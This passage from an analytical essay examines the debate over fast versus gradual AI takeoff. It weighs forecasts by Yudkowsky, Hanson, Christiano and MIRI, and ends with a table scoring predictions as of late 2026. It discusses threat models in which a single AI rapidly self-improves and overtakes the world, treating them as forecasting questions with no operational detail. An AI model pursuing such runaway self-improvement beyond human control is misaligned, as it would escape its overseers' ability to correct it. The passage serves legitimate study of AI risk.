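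The success of simple learning methods also doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be. Byrnes's case for a sharp takeoff, for example, starts from the idea that the brain learns by such methods.

### Can anything before the end count as evidence?

Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that their work on automation will destroy the world. The three complain in their essay that there is no standard argument for them to answer. One reader replied that they were refusing to consider anything but empirical evidence, a tactic Yudkowsky had criticised long before.

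A simple example shows why evidence is so scarce. Alice and Bob agree that the world will end within a year. Alice says it will end on the last day, while Bob thinks every day is equally likely. If the world survives a fraction t of the year, the odds shift towards Alice by a factor of 1/(1 − t), because she gave survival to that point a probability of 1 and Bob gave it 1 − t. The factor is 2 after six months and 10 after nine-tenths of the year. If the world ends in August, Bob will have been right even though every day before then counted against him.

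In the dispute about takeoff, the variable is AI's economic impact instead of time. The gradualists, like Alice, expect AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks it could happen at a much lower level. Suppose this person spreads their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, a range of six factors of ten. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, already 55% of the way along that range, so the odds should have shifted towards the gradualists by a factor of about 2.2. At $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

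Defenders of fast takeoff can object that they never made such a prediction. Physicists can use conservation of energy to calculate how much energy a radioactive atom releases when it decays, but not when it will decay, and this is not a flaw in the law. Similarly, a theory about what happens after somebody builds the right kind of AI need not predict how much money language models will earn beforehand. The first few billion dollars are especially weak evidence, because people on either side could have expected AI to earn that much. Translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s.

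This objection is good when AI revenue is low, but it gets weaker as revenue grows. If earlier systems transform the world first, the takeoff is slow by definition, so anyone who predicts a fast one must also predict a ceiling on what earlier AI will do. If someone expects the takeoff to begin when AI revenue is between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year, revenue of $20 billion is no evidence against them, but by $1 trillion the odds will have moved against them by a factor of two. Their forecast also rules out a takeoff from an obscure basement project, because AI would by then be a huge industry.

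This kind of evidence can't test some parts of Yudkowsky's forecast. In his debate with Hanson, he expected that bringing an AI to a critical point would take some years, and that the AI would then improve a hundredfold to a millionfold before it developed nanotechnology. The absence of such growth before the critical point is therefore almost no evidence about what would happen after it.

Past events can still weaken the case for a dramatic final stage. People believed in a local FOOM partly because they expected that a few insights would be enough, that compute would matter little and that projects would be unable to share their improvements. Each of these expectations implied something about the years before takeoff. If they turn out to be wrong, a local FOOM may still happen, but people need other reasons to believe in it, such as the recent evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

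Some critics have declared the matter settled too early. In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the "singularity", the point at which technology changes the world beyond recognition. The first expected smooth and predictable acceleration, the second expected a future that people can't foresee because it will contain minds smarter than theirs, and the third expected an intelligence explosion. A later LessWrong post said the first two had been the most accurate and the third had been "interestingly wrong". Readers replied that nobody could write a retrospective on an event that had not happened.

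The post's author also argued that the energy needed for computing rules out a rapid intelligence explosion, since an AI can't get much more power within hours or weeks. One reader answered that the physical limits are so far above today's computers that they rule out very little. The reader is right about those limits, but the time needed to build power stations and chip factories could still slow an AI down.

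### Yudkowsky's defence

In the 2021 conversations that MIRI published, Yudkowsky admitted that his picture in the debate with Hanson was wrong, and said that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued. But he thought his mistake was not going far enough, and that reality was ["far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer"]. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, he argued, but GPT-3 handled a wide range of tasks with an even simpler design than Yudkowsky himself had expected.

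1a3orn searched the book for Yudkowsky's argument that simple designs would generalise widely and could not find it clearly stated. Even if Yudkowsky did make the argument, GPT-3's success supports only part of his old position. Language models turned out to be more general than Hanson expected but needed far more compute than Yudkowsky expected, and placing the two men at opposite ends of a single scale hides that each was partly wrong.

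Yudkowsky responds that companies spend so much on compute because researchers aren't clever enough to do without it, not because computer science requires it. He may be right, but nobody can easily test this without writing the program he thinks is possible. He also offers this explanation after the fact, and a forecast of how people will build AI has to allow for how clever the researchers are.

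MIRI has also said that critics misunderstand what it means by a sudden jump. Soon after Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", Rob Bensinger of MIRI relayed an explanation from Soares. Soares based his case on differences between AI designs, not on one system leaping ahead during its training. He expected teams to build AI in different ways, and some designs to improve far more steeply than others. A search engine, for example, improves very quickly as it goes from not working at all to working a little. A new AI design might similarly overtake all human knowledge within an afternoon, soon after its makers got it working.

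Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she too was usually comparing each new system with the one before. A leap during training matters only if it leaves the finished system far ahead of earlier ones. Soares's version can be tested because it predicts that newcomers with new designs will sometimes pass everyone else by a wide margin. The leading language models have mostly passed one another by small margins, which counts against his version, although Soares could say that nobody has tried the right design yet.

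Some of Yudkowsky's critics have also claimed too much. One forum writer said that machine learning researchers had "overturned" Yudkowsky's account of a single self-improving AI. A reader objected that people still disagreed about this thirteen years after the debate, and the writer agreed to use a weaker word. Both had the impression that gradual takeoff had become the majority view on LessWrong, though not by an overwhelming margin, and mainly because of Christiano. A change of opinion on a forum is weak evidence that takeoff will be gradual, especially if one respected writer caused much of the change.

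### The critics' own forecasts

Hanson's record looks worse when the comparison includes his own AI forecasts. He predicted that AI able to use Cyc's database would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models have refuted the first prediction and are strong evidence against the second. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Zack_M_Davis raised both predictions, and Kokotajlo added that AI no longer looked likely to be a collection of specialised modules from different suppliers.

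In the same discussion, Christiano called Hanson's expectation that human-level AI was about 300 years away "particularly crazy". Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, and whether progress was speeding up. One researcher, Melanie Mitchell, estimated that AI had covered 5% of the distance in analogical reasoning in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take another 380 years. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten of the letter puzzles that researchers use to study such reasoning, and it got nine right. Ten easy puzzles don't cover all of analogical reasoning, but if AI had come only 5% of the way, it should not have been able to solve them so soon.

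Larger groups have made similar mistakes. Metaculus users forecast when a single AI system could handle both language tasks and a game. One of them, David Johnston, recalled that he had expected this by 2034, while the community expected it by 2042. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that did both kinds of task, and he moved his forecast to 2026. Johnston said he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine these abilities. Kokotajlo thought the forecasters should have reacted earlier, because Gato only combined methods that had already been published.

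Christiano, who criticised both men, made the same kind of error when he gave AI only an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. METR's staff didn't expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic. The gradualists have therefore predicted how companies would build AI more reliably than how soon it would gain particular abilities. Yudkowsky recognised earlier than most people that AI would be general and important, but he was wrong about how much compute and how many people it would take.

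In the table, "untested" means that the event which would decide the matter has not had a chance to happen.

| Prediction | Author and date | What would count against it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology that can destroy humanity arrives by 2010 | Yudkowsky, 1999 | No such technology by the end of 2010 | Failed |
| His institute builds an AI that surpasses humans by 2020 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | No such AI from the institute by then | Failed |
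| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Leading systems that depend on facts entered by hand | Held |
| AI projects can't easily use one another's improvements | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Competitors adopting the same designs | Failed |
| A small team with little compute builds the AI that takes off | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Large companies with huge data centres getting there first | Failed as an account of language models; untested for other kinds of AI |
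| A human-level mind could run on an old desktop computer | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Proof that such a mind needs far more compute | Untested |
| World output grows at an ordinary rate until AI takes over | Yudkowsky, 2021 | AI sharply raising world growth first | Held so far; the decisive period is untested |
| AI designs converge and projects share improvements | Hanson, 2008 | Rivals keeping incompatible designs | Held |
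| Brain emulations are slightly more likely to come first | Hanson, 2008 | Human-level AI before any emulation | Very likely to fail |
| AI can use Cyc well before it can use ordinary writing | Hanson, in the debate with Yudkowsky | Language models arriving first | Failed |
| Weaker AI transforms the world before superintelligence | Christiano, 2018 | A superintelligence appearing in a nearly unchanged economy | Held for AI revenue; untested for world output |
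| A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | None by the end of 2027, with no slowdown | Untested |
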